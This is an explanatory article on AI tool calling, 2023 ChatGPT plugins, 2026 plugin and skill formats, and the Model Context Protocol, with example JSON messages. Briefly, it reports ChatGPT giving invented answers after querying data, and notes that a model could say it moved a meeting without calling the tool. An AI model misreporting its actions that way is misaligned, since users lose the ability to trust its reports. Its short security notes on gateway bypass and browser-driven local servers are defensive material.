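# Plugins and tool servers for AI assistants: how models call them and what risks they bring

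## How does a language model use a tool?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is an application built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and generates the text likely to come next. A model alone can draft an email but cannot send it, and it has no access to today's weather or anyone's calendar. For these it needs tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a web search or a calendar update, that another program can run when the model generates a request. The model uses tools in the same way whether they come from plugins, which are add-ons that someone installs, or from tool servers, which the assistant contacts while it works, without the user noticing.

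A language model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a short structured passage that names the tool and supplies its arguments. The host is the application that runs the model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or a coding agent. It finds the call in the model's output, runs the function or forwards the call to a program that does, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Anthropic's *How tool use works* calls this a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, the model determines when and how to call them, and other code runs them.

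### The tool definition

For most tools, all that the model has to go on before the first call is the tool definition: a name, a description in plain language and a format for the arguments. Here is a complete one, for an invented calendar tool, in the format that Anthropic's *Define tools* lays out:

```json
{
  "name": "move_meeting",
  "description": "Moves one meeting in the user's calendar to another day, at the same time of day, and emails the new date to everyone on the guest list. Use it only when the user asks for a change. It fails if the day holds no meeting or more than one. It does not create or cancel meetings.",
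  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "current_date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The day of the meeting now, as YYYY-MM-DD"
      },
      "new_date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The day to move it to, as YYYY-MM-DD"
      }
    },
    "required": ["current_date", "new_date"]
  }
}
```

The last part follows JSON Schema, a standard notation for the shape of data, and here it requires two pieces of text. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent part is named `parameters`, and a separate `strict` setting makes calls match the schema reliably instead of on a best-effort basis. The setting covers only the form of a call, so a call with the wrong Friday in it still passes.

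The code that moves the meeting appears nowhere in the definition. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, write a tool as four things, *t* = {*n*, *d*, *p*, *e*}: name, documentation, parameters and the executable function. Given a user's query *q* and *k* tools, the model samples its output *s* from

*P*(*s* | *q*, (*n*₁, *d*₁, *p*₁), …, (*n*ₖ, *d*ₖ, *p*ₖ))

and *e* has dropped out. When the output contains a call, the system computes the result *r* = *e*(arguments) and appends it, and the model samples again from the longer text. So if `move_meeting` really deleted the meeting, nothing in the model's input would differ until the result came back, and not even then if the result read "moved".

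Anthropic publishes definitions for a few tools that do common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files, and trains Claude on them. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalent tools that developers define themselves.

### How definitions go in and calls come out

Tool definitions enter the model as text, like the rest of its input. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, using a syntax it has trained the model on. Anthropic builds a system prompt from a template that contains, in order, a line stating that tools are available, formatting instructions, the definitions, and the developer's own instructions. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists the fixed overhead as 286 tokens (word fragments) for Claude Opus 5.5 in its default setting. The definitions add to that total and take up room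 in the model's input for as long as the tools stay loaded.

The literal text of tool definitions and calls is easiest to inspect in gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of models with downloadable parameters. OpenAI's guide to their "harmony" format shows each definition as a type declaration resembling the programming language TypeScript, with the descriptions as comments. A call begins with a header that names the recipient, such as `functions.get_current_weather`. The arguments follow in JSON, and a special token marks the end of the call and signals generation to stop. A finished answer ends in a different token, so the software around the model can tell a call from an answer without interpreting any prose. After a call, the software runs the function, appends the output as a message under the tool's name, and starts the model again.

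When a host reaches a model over an API (here, a programming interface to the provider's servers), the provider handles this formatting and the host receives a structured object with the tool's name and arguments. This translation can fail. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns companies that serve the models that a prompt in the wrong format will, at the least, make function calling worse. A single developer's forum post, *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, describes a failure in the host. On questions that needed about five or more tool calls, the host parsed the earlier calls correctly but then failed to recognise one, treated its raw text as the final answer and ended the run.

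Special tokens and training make tool calls reliable, but a crude version works without them. Cardoso (2023), in *How ChatGPT Plugins (could) work*, built one on a Microsoft chatbot framework. His prompt described a to-do-list service and told ChatGPT to write any web request between two tags. The framework watched for the tags, made the request and passed the response back to the model, without showing the user any of these steps. Getting this to work took many rounds of trial and error. Because the model could now write a request to any server on the internet, Cardoso limited the framework to a single domain.

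### One request through the agent loop

Suppose that on Wednesday 7 October 2026 a user in Leeds types, "Move tomorrow's meeting to Friday if it will rain." The host offers the model two tools, `get_forecast` and the `move_meeting` tool above, and puts the date and the user's city into the prompt. In the agent loop that follows, the model calls a tool, reads the result and produces the next step, repeating these steps until it stops.

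| Step | What the user sees | What the host sees and does | What the model reads or writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Their own message | Combines the message with the instructions, both definitions, the date and the city, and sends it all to the model | Reads all of this as one text |
| 2. First call | Perhaps a note, "Checking the forecast" | Receives a call instead of an answer and finds the function of that name | Writes `get_forecast` with `{"city": "Leeds", "date": "2026-10-08"}` and stops |
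| 3. First result | The same note | Queries a weather service with its own access key, then sends the whole conversation again with the result at the end | Reads the earlier text, its own call and `{"chance_of_rain": 0.85}`; never reads the key |
| 4. Second call | An approval prompt, if the host uses one | Runs `move_meeting`; the calendar changes and the emails go out | Writes `move_meeting` with `{"current_date": "2026-10-08", "new_date": "2026-10-09"}` and stops |
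| 5. Second result | Nothing new in the chat | Sends the conversation a third time, with the new result | Reads `{"status": "moved", "emails_sent": 4}` |
| 6. Final answer | "Rain is likely tomorrow, so I moved the meeting to Friday." | Finds no call in the output, displays the text and ends the loop | Writes the sentence and stops |

Anthropic describes the host's side as a loop that runs the tools and continues the conversation as long as the model stops because of a tool call. The loop ends when the model stops for any other reason, such as a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal. The host's code does not contain the "if" from the user's sentence. The interpretation of 85% as "it will rain" came from the model's second output, and nobody had specified what should happen at 45%.

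A model can also invent an argument that the user didn't supply. If the user had not named Friday, the model would have had to ask for a date or make one up. Anthropic notes that its Opus models are much more likely to ask for a missing value, while Sonnet models may infer one. In its example, the user asks only "What's the weather?" and the model calls the weather tool with New York as the location.

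The host decides how much the user sees of the steps between the request and the final answer. The gpt-oss format has separate channels for final answers, reasoning and commentary. The commentary channel carries most calls to a developer's tools and sometimes a short plan meant for the user. OpenAI advises developers not to show the reasoning channel to end users, because it has not trained that text to the same safety standard as final answers. The final answer is also only text, so a model could write "I moved the meeting" without having written the call to move it. The user would have to check the calendar or the host's record of calls to find out.

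Coding agents run the same cycle for longer. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the core of OpenAI's Codex as a loop that takes the user's input and has the model generate either tool calls or replies, with extra mechanisms to manage the growing text. Anthropic describes its own coding agent, Claude Code, in nearly the same words. Sometimes the loop runs outside the developer's application. Anthropic executes calls to web search and a few other tools on its own servers, so one request may trigger several searches before the application gets anything back.

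### Tools that read and tools that write

`get_forecast` only reads data, while `move_meeting` writes, meaning it changes something outside the conversation. Looking up the forecast twice changes nothing, but moving the meeting sends four people an email with the new date. The two calls look alike to the host, and none of the five fields in OpenAI's definition format (type, name, description, parameters, strict) marks whether a tool reads or writes. To treat the two tools differently, the host has to get that information from somewhere else.

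The distinction between tools that read information and tools that take actions is also not always clear. A reading tool sends its arguments to whoever runs the service, so a search query can reveal private text from the conversation. A general-purpose tool can both read and act. For example, a mouse click in a web browser may open an article or place an order.

Tools that modify things seem to be making up a growing share of use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from public tool servers and had a language model sort them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something. Human checkers agreed with the sorting 81% of the time. Action tools were 36% of the tools on offer, but their share of use, measured by downloads, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly for medium-stakes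 work such as editing files. A download records an installation, not a call, and Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download figures. Connections that people add inside a chat assistant are mostly not counted. The figures are therefore decent evidence of what developers install, but weak evidence of how often an ordinary assistant changes anything.

### Where the design came from

The loop goes back to research on prompting. In *ReAct* (October 2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B model a handful of worked examples, each a written sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, and the model continued the pattern on new questions. To answer questions using Wikipedia, it could search for a page, look up a string in it, or finish with an answer. On Fever, a fact-checking test, the method scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for step-by-step reasoning without actions.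 On HotpotQA, where each question draws on several articles, it scored slightly lower, at 27.4% against 29.4%, and one frequent failure was that the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed that mixing reasoning with action explained the method's success. It attributed success in tasks such as the household text game AlfWorld to close similarity between the examples and the task. Tool calling today relies more on tool definitions and training than on worked examples, so the criticism probably applies to it only indirectly.

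In *Toolformer* (February 2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model GPT-J to call tools. They first had it insert possible calls into ordinary web text, then ran the calls. They kept a call only if seeing it with its result reduced the model's error in predicting the following words by at least a set threshold, compared with both seeing no call and seeing the call without its result. Then they trained the model on the text with the remaining calls. All five tools (question answering, Wikipedia search, calculator, calendar, translation) only returned information, and the tests allowed at most one call per input, so the model did not yet call tools in a loop. OpenAI brought trained tool calling to its commercial API on 13 June 2023. *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) announced new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned to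 detect when a request needed a function and to answer with matching JSON. In *OpenAI*, a blog post of the same day, the software developer Simon Willison called this effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. OpenAI was already testing ChatGPT plugins, and it advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before a model sends an email, posts online or buys something.

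## What is a plugin, and how has its meaning changed since 2023?

When OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, each one described a single web service that the model could call. In late 2026, a plugin is a package that usually contains written instructions for the model, connections to tool servers, or both. Some plugins also contain programs that run on the user's computer. OpenAI shut down the original plugins in 2024 and revived the name in 2026, so older articles about "ChatGPT plugins" describe a product that no longer exists.

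### The plugins of 2023

A developer who wanted to offer a plugin needed a web service with an API, plus two files described in OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*. One was an OpenAPI specification, a standard description of the requests a web service accepts and the responses it returns. The other was a manifest, a short file with the plugin's name, sign-in method, contact details and a link to the OpenAPI file.

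The manifest had separate descriptions for people and for the model. In OpenAI's to-do-list example, the description for people was "Manages your TODOs!" and the one for the model was "An app for managing a user's TODOs". The two could differ much more in a real plugin, because the model's description also served as operating instructions.

At the start of a conversation, the user chose which plugins to enable, and ChatGPT added their documentation to the model's input. Installing a plugin put no software on the user's computer. According to a guide from MIT Sloan, users could enable up to three plugins per session, and ChatGPT might not use any of them for a given prompt.

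Twelve companies, including Expedia, Slack and Wolfram, built the first plugins. OpenAI hosted two more, a web browser and a Python code interpreter. It let the browser only fetch pages, not submit forms, and gave the interpreter no internet access.

In *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*, published the day after the announcement, Willison (2023) described connecting ChatGPT to Datasette, his open-source software for publishing databases online. Datasette already had an API that accepted queries in SQL, the standard database language, so he only had to add the two files. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of his OpenAPI file.

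Willison's description of the plugin for human readers was "Run SQL against data in Datasette." His description for the model was a paragraph long and specified the SQLite dialect, explained how to list the tables and their columns, and banned the PRAGMA command, which Datasette rejects. He repeated the ban in several forms because the model kept trying the command. He later suspected that ChatGPT had not been re-reading his edits, in which case the repetition was probably unnecessary.

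He then asked which plugins were the most popular, meaning add-ons for Datasette. ChatGPT wrote a SQL query to get the names and star counts of the five add-ons with the most stars from the data on his server.

The server returned five records, led by `datasette-dashboards` with 84 stars, and ChatGPT turned them into a readable reply. Neither of Willison's files defined "popular" or mentioned stars. The model used stars as the measure without being told to, much as it turned an 85% chance of rain into "it will rain" in the earlier example.

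A couple of times, ChatGPT also looked up the right data but then gave an invented answer, a failure that the query log would not show. Willison noticed this when queries returned a lot of text, and he guessed that ChatGPT was cutting the results to fit its input limit and making up what was missing. He called it an extremely serious problem for a tool meant to query a database.

### Custom GPTs, apps and the return of the name

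The first plugins never became popular. In June 2023, Willison wrote in *ChatGPT plugins don't have PMF* (product-market fit, or whether enough people want a product) that he used browsing and the code interpreter every day but hadn't kept using any third-party plugin. He cited Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on a website, while people who don't know find it hard to guide the model to it by chatting.

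These are two people's impressions, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently agreed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI pissed off developers by phasing out plugins* reports that he said in an interview that plugins lacked product-market fit, and that OpenAI later asked for the article about the interview to be taken down. OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen on 6 November 2023, the day of its developer conference. *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that links to the company's help article, says that users could no longer install plugins or start conversations with them from 19 March 2024, and that existing conversations could continue until 9 April.

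Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, replaced plugins. According to Drag's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, they arrived in November 2023, and a store for them opened in January 2024. A custom GPT can contain instructions, example prompts, reference files, built-in capabilities such as web search, and either apps or actions, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. An action connects the GPT to an external API that its builder defines, so it is the closest successor to a 2023 plugin.

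Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI's claim that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins, but the user's role had changed. Plugin users picked up to three services and combined them in an ordinary chat, whereas a GPT's builder chose the services in advance and also wrote the instructions.

The word "plugin" returned through coding tools. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* introduced packages that could hold shortcuts, specialised agents, connections to tool servers and automatic scripts. Alpic's *In ChatGPT Codex merge, OpenAI combines apps and plugins* describes two separate developments at OpenAI. ChatGPT gained a directory of apps in December 2025, built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open protocol through which most assistants now reach tool servers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, began getting its own plugins in March 2026,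 starting with about 20 integrations such as Slack, GitHub and Google Drive.

OpenAI merged the two on 9 July 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *Official release notes (2026-07-09)* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's notes for that day, records that a Plugin Directory replaced the App Directory. ChatGPT and Codex now share this directory. OpenAI still uses "app" to mean a connector, the authorised link to an outside service that a plugin may include.

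The merger left custom GPTs without a clear role, and OpenAI is now retiring them in stages. By August 2026 people with personal accounts could no longer create or publish new ones, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. On 26 October OpenAI stopped affected Enterprise workspaces from creating new GPTs, though existing ones kept working. The standard retirement date is 11 December 2026. Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and customers with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027.

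Creators can convert a GPT into a plugin once OpenAI enables the option for their account. The GPT's instructions become a skill and its reference files move across, but Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026) reports that creators will often have to rebuild custom actions through connectors or MCP servers. enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned users that the new plugin may behave differently and advised creators to test it on their usual tasks. People who used the old GPT do not get the plugin automatically; its creator has to share it with them.

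The practical argument for the change is that it avoids duplicate work. A custom GPT bundles its instructions, files and connections, so a company with a hundred GPTs that all use the same customer database has to repeat the setup a hundred times, according to Info Data. With plugins, the company can connect the database once and write separate instructions for each job.

### Inside a plugin in 2026

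The main parts of a plugin differ in what they contain and where they can be used. In the table, Work is ChatGPT's agent for long tasks, and Cowork is roughly its equivalent in Claude's apps.

| Part | What it is | ChatGPT and Codex | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files | Yes, depending on plan and settings | Chat, Cowork and Claude Code |
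| Connector | An authorised link to an outside service; OpenAI calls it an app | Yes | Yes, but a connector that runs on the user's computer does not work in chat |
| Command | Saved instructions that the user starts by typing a name | No; the author has to turn it into a skill | Chat, Cowork and Claude Code |
| Agent | A specialised assistant to which the main one can hand a job | No; the author has to turn it into a skill | Cowork and Claude Code |
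| Hook | A program that runs at set moments, such as after each tool call | Work and Codex | Cowork and Claude Code |

ChatGPT plugins can also include extensions, such as an interactive view inside the conversation, and app templates, which an administrator has to configure before anyone can use them.

Each 2023 plugin existed to let the model call a web service, but a 2026 plugin may contain no tools. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* notes that some plugins contain only skills and connect to no outside service. Such a plugin changes how the model does a job with the tools it already has.

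Skills, commands and agents are largely text for a model to read, which is why OpenAI's guide for Claude Code plugin developers can recommend rewriting commands and agents as skills. Hooks, by contrast, are code that the host runs when a certain event occurs, whether or not the model calls them. According to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, installing a plugin on the web does not deploy its hook scripts, which have to be present on the machine where the work happens. The same plugin can therefore do more on a desktop computer than in a browser.

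### How a skill loads

The central file in a skill is `SKILL.md`. Here is one for the calendar tool from the previous section, invented for illustration:

```markdown
---
name: reschedule-meeting
description: Checks that everyone is free before moving a meeting. Use when the user wants to change the date of a meeting.
---
1. Check whether each guest is free on the new day.
2. If someone is busy, suggest the next two days that suit everyone.
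3. If any guest works abroad, read references/holidays.md first.
4. Call move_meeting only after the user has agreed to the day.
```

At the start of a conversation, the host gives the model only the name and description of each available skill. If the user then writes, "Move tomorrow's meeting to Friday," the model can recognise that the request fits this skill's description and load the rest of the file, usually with a tool call. The four numbered steps become part of the model's input only at this point. The model reads the list of holidays only if a guest works abroad. If the folder contained a script, the host could run it and show the model the output without adding the code to the model's input.

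This arrangement saves space in the model's context. In 2023, ChatGPT supplied the documentation for every enabled plugin, whether or not the conversation needed it. A user today can have dozens of skills installed, and each adds only a few sentences until it is used. Willison's advice about SQLite would fit well in a skill, because it matters only when someone asks about the database.

The drawback is that the model may not read a skill if its description is vague. If the description were just "Helps with calendars", the model might call `move_meeting` without reading the instruction to check who is free. Users can avoid this by selecting the skill themselves. In Claude's chat, they type a slash and pick it from a menu.

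A loaded skill is also only advice. Step 4 is an instruction to wait for the user's agreement, but nothing in the file can stop the model from calling the tool early. If the user needs a guarantee, the host has to provide it, for example with an approval prompt.

The skill also has no calendar access of its own. It mentions `move_meeting`, but a connector or the host has to provide that tool.

### What installation leaves undone

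Anthropic states that adding a plugin to Claude does not add a connector to the user's account or sign them in to anything. The plugin's page shows whether each connector is "Connected", "Not connected" or "Not added", and the user has to complete any missing steps. The skills load either way. If a user installs a plugin with this skill and a calendar connector, Claude could therefore read the instructions for rescheduling a meeting but have no way to reach the calendar.

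ChatGPT works in a similar way. Installing a plugin may open a sign-in page, but the user still has to authorise the account, and the plugin cannot exceed the permissions of that account or of the workspace. One example is OpenAI's own Data plugin, which answers questions about a company's business data. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) for 10 September, users install it from the directory and start it by typing `@Data`. Its data sources may still need separate setup, and its queries run with the connected account's existing permissions.

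These limits protect accounts the user has not yet connected, but do less for those already connected. If someone linked their calendar to Claude six months ago, the new plugin's connector shows as "Connected" and Anthropic asks for no further step. The plugin's skills can then direct the model to use a link the user authorised for another purpose. Permission settings for individual actions still apply, but the user does not see the sign-in page again, and so loses a prompt that might have made them stop and think.

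Disabling an app in ChatGPT blocks the plugin functions that need it, but the plugin and its other skills can stay in place. For the plugin from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, OpenAI warns that disconnecting does not cancel a trade the user has already submitted, and that a reply in the chat does not by itself confirm that a trade went through. The user has to check with Coinbase.

### Agent Plugins 1.0

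By mid-2026, several hosts had plugin formats that held much the same things in different places. In *Agent Plugins Explained*, Gules gives an example from his employer, Upstash. Its Context7 server supplies coding agents with up-to-date documentation for software libraries, and Upstash had built four plugins for it, one each for Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and GitHub Copilot.

Agent Plugins 1.0, published on 6 August 2026, is a common format meant to reduce this duplication. The web-hosting company Vercel started the project. Its *Introducing Agent Plugins* credits Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, with helping to refine the proposal. On the same day, Google announced in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* that it was joining as a core maintainer. The products that supported the format at launch were ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor,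 GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code.

A plugin in this format is an ordinary folder. The calendar example could look like this:

```text
meeting-helper/
├── plugin.json
├── mcp.json
└── skills/
    └── reschedule-meeting/
        ├── SKILL.md
        └── references/
            └── holidays.md
```

The Agent Plugins specification requires only one file, `plugin.json`, with two required fields, the plugin's name and an identifier for the format version. A plugin can also include skills, in `skills/`, and connections to tool servers, in `mcp.json`. Each entry in `mcp.json` either names a program for the host to start on the user's computer or gives the address of a remote server. If one server fails to start, the host must still load the rest of the plugin.

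The format covers skills and MCP servers but not commands, agents or hooks, because these still vary too much between hosts. Plugin authors can put such extras in a folder reserved for a particular host, and other hosts ignore it. Copilot's folder is named `com.github.copilot/`, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026).

Vercel promises authors that a plugin will "automatically carry between supporting clients" ("clients" is the specification's word for hosts). The files do carry over, but some of the plugin's functions may not work, because a host can comply with the specification while supporting only skills. Such a host would load the advice on rescheduling meetings from the example above but ignore the calendar server that the advice depends on.

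The specification also leaves most security decisions to the host. It forbids authors to put passwords or other secrets in the package, where anyone with a copy could read them, and it has no settings for signing in. Hosts must refuse to open a package file whose path leads outside the plugin's folder. The specification states that this rule is not a sandbox, because it does not restrict which files a server program from the plugin can open once the host starts it.

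Anthropic created both components that the format packages, MCP and the skill format, but was not among the companies behind the launch. In August, Crosley noted in *Agent Plugins 1.0* that Anthropic was not a maintainer and that Claude Code kept its own plugin format. This had apparently not changed by mid-November 2026, when Anthropic's instructions for uploading a plugin still required `.claude-plugin/plugin.json`, the manifest of its own format.

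The split matters little for skills, because Claude plugins and Agent Plugins can use the same `SKILL.md` files. OpenAI's submission portal accepts a Claude plugin that contains only skills and converts its manifest to OpenAI's own format, `.codex-plugin/plugin.json`. OpenAI asks authors to replace most mentions of Claude in the instructions with a neutral term such as "the model".

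## What is a tool server, and what passes between it and the assistant?

A tool server is a program that offers tools to a host through a standard protocol, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If a plugin's `mcp.json` lists a calendar server, the host connects to that server, fetches its tool definitions and adds them to the model's input. When the model writes a call to `move_meeting`, the host forwards the call to the server, which changes the calendar.

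### Why assistants needed a protocol

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems, as Granados recounts in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). Before that, each combination of assistant and service needed its own code, so connecting 10 assistants to 50 services would take 10 × 50 = 500 integrations. With a shared protocol, each assistant implements the host's side once and each service implements the server's side once, so 10 + 50 = 60 implementations are enough. Adding an eleventh assistant then takes one more implementation instead of 50 more integrations.

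The Model Context Protocol overview names the Language Server Protocol as an inspiration. The Language Server Protocol lets many code editors share the same support for a programming language, so developers don't have to rewrite it for each editor.

The count of 60 slightly understates the work. Every server still needs code that translates between MCP and its own service, and the assistant and server still have to agree on how users sign in. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of 28 July 2026, implementers spend most of their integration time on authorisation.

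### Hosts, clients and servers

The host has the same role in MCP as before. For each server, it creates a client, a component that handles only the connection to that server. A host with a weather server and a calendar server therefore runs two clients.

The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol specification says the conversation should stay with the host. Servers should receive only the information they need and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. In the earlier example, the weather server would receive "Leeds" and a date but nothing about the meeting.

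This separation is incomplete because the model reads the results from all the servers as one text. It can copy part of the calendar server's result into its next call to the weather server, and the host would have to inspect the call's arguments to detect this.

A server can offer three kinds of things. The protocol that Anthropic created assigns control over each of them to a different party:

| Offering | What it is | Who should decide when to use it | Example from a calendar server |
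|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A function that the server runs | The model | `move_meeting` |
| Resource | Data that the host can add to the model's input | The host application | This week's appointments |
| Prompt | A ready-made message or workflow | The user | A "plan my week" command in a menu |

"Prompt" has a narrower meaning here than usual, closer to a command in a plugin. Who decides is also only a design intention, because Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets hosts present tools through any interface. A host could make the user click a button for every call.

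The specification is weak on consent. Its overview states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the same page makes "must" binding only in capitals, and here it is in lower case. The page on tools recommends, with a capitalized "SHOULD", that a human always be able to deny a call. The overview also states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. A host can therefore run `get_forecast` without asking anyone and still exchange valid MCP messages.

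### Local and remote servers

MCP originally connected a single application, such as Claude Desktop, to a server program on the same machine, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol. Remote servers later became the other main type.

| | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the user's computer, where the host starts it | On the provider's machines, where it is already running |
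| How messages travel | Through the program's standard input and output (stdio) | As web requests (Streamable HTTP) |
| Whom it serves | Normally the host that started it | Many hosts and users at once |
| What it can reach | The files and programs open to the user's account, unless something restricts it | The provider's systems, and any accounts that users have authorised |
| How the host cancels a call | It sends a cancellation message | It closes the response |

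A local server is not necessarily private. One that manages an online calendar has to contact the calendar company, and it can also send data elsewhere. A remote server cannot open files on the user's computer by itself, but it receives whatever the model puts in the arguments.

A developer can also run a web-style server on the user's machine, for example while testing it. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) recommends that the server accept connections only from that machine and requires it to check the `Origin` header, which identifies the website behind a browser's request. Without these protections, a malicious web page could send commands to the server through the visitor's browser.

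### One exchange, message by message

MCP names its versions by date. The messages below follow the current version, 2026-07-28, and come from an invented remote weather server that provides `get_forecast`, the tool in the earlier Leeds example.

The host first requests the list of tools:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/list",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
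      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ExampleHost",
        "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": {}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The outer structure is JSON-RPC, a general convention for requesting an action from another program. The `_meta` part holds the protocol version, the host's name and the optional features the host supports. "Elicitation" is the ability to show the user a question from the server.

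The server replies with its tool definitions, in this case only one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "get_forecast",
        "description": "Returns the chance of rain in one city on one day.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "city": {"type": "string"},
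            "date": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"}
          },
          "required": ["city", "date"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The repeated `id` matches the reply to the request. The host then converts the definition to the format that its model's provider uses.

The last two fields let the host keep a copy of the list. Here the host may treat the copy as fresh for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, and `public` allows a shared cache to give the same copy to different users. A server whose list depends on who has signed in would use `private`. The host can ignore both fields. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python software for building servers sets the time to zero and the scope to `private` by default, so a server gets no benefit from caching unless the developer changes these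 settings.

Servers should also list their tools in the same order each time. Companies that run models can save work by reusing their processing of an earlier request when a new one starts with the same text, and if the tools are reordered, the text no longer matches. To learn of changes before its copy of the list expires, a host can keep a separate request open and receive a notification when the list changes.

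When the user asks about rain, the model writes a call, and the host turns it into a web request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_forecast

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_forecast",
    "arguments": {"city": "Leeds", "date": "2026-10-08"},
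    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ExampleHost",
        "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": {}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The headers, the lines at the top of the request, repeat the method and tool name given in the body. A company can put a gateway that reads only the headers in front of its servers and use it to limit, for example, how often anyone calls `move_meeting`. The server has to reject a request whose headers and body don't match. Otherwise someone could get a request past the gateway by naming `get_forecast` in the headers and a different tool in the body.

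The server looks up the forecast and returns the result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "{\"chance_of_rain\": 0.85}"}
    ],
    "structuredContent": {"chance_of_rain": 0.85},
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The figure appears twice, as text and as structured data that other software can process more easily. The host adds the result to the model's input, and the agent loop continues.

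Some failures also go back to the model as results, with `isError` set to `true`. If the model requests a forecast for a date in the past, the server can explain the mistake and the model can try again with another date. In the November 2025 revision, Anthropic and the protocol's other maintainers clarified that invalid arguments belong in this category. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a different kind of error, which the host may not pass on to the model because the model is less likely to be able to fix it.

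### What changed when sessions disappeared

Until the 2026-07-28 revision, a host had to send an `initialize` message with its protocol version and capabilities before it could do anything else. The server could reply with a session ID, which the host then included in every later request.

This was awkward for large services, which run many copies of the same server and spread requests among them. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless Updates* explains that only one copy held the session in memory, which tied the host to that copy. A later request that reached a different copy could fail with a "session not found" error.

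Developers also disagreed about what a session was. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation describes the risk that instructions from one conversation will influence another when both share a session on one server. A team at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, first ran its server without sessions. That worked well, but the team could not tell which clients were making which calls, so it started using session IDs for its usage statistics.

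Now there is no opening exchange and no session ID. Each request carries its own `_meta`, and any copy of the server can handle it. A host can send a `server/discover` request to learn a server's capabilities in advance, but it doesn't have to.

According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, if the connection breaks during a response, the host loses that response and has to send the call again as a new request. This matters for tools that change data, such as `move_meeting`, because the server may have moved the meeting and emailed the guests just before the connection failed. The second call might then find no meeting on the old date, or move a different one. Server developers have to guard against this themselves.

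### Handles, or how a server remembers

Many jobs take several calls. A shopping server, for example, has to put each item in the right basket. Under the old design, it could use the session to identify the basket. The Model Context Protocol proposal to remove sessions replaces this with a handle, an identifier that the server returns in one result and takes as an argument in later calls.

For example, the model calls `create_basket`, and the server returns the ID `bsk_a1b2c3`. To add an item, the model calls `add_item` with that ID and the product's code. The server stores the basket's contents under the ID, and the model copies the ID from one call to the next.

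The protocol treats handles as ordinary text, with no special format, which has the advantage of making them visible to the user. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation compares two ways to choose which system's records a tool should read. With a hidden "current environment" setting, two calls can change the setting at about the same time, and the result depends on which change came last. If the model has to include the environment's ID in each call, an approval prompt can show the user that the tool is about to read from the live system rather than a test copy.

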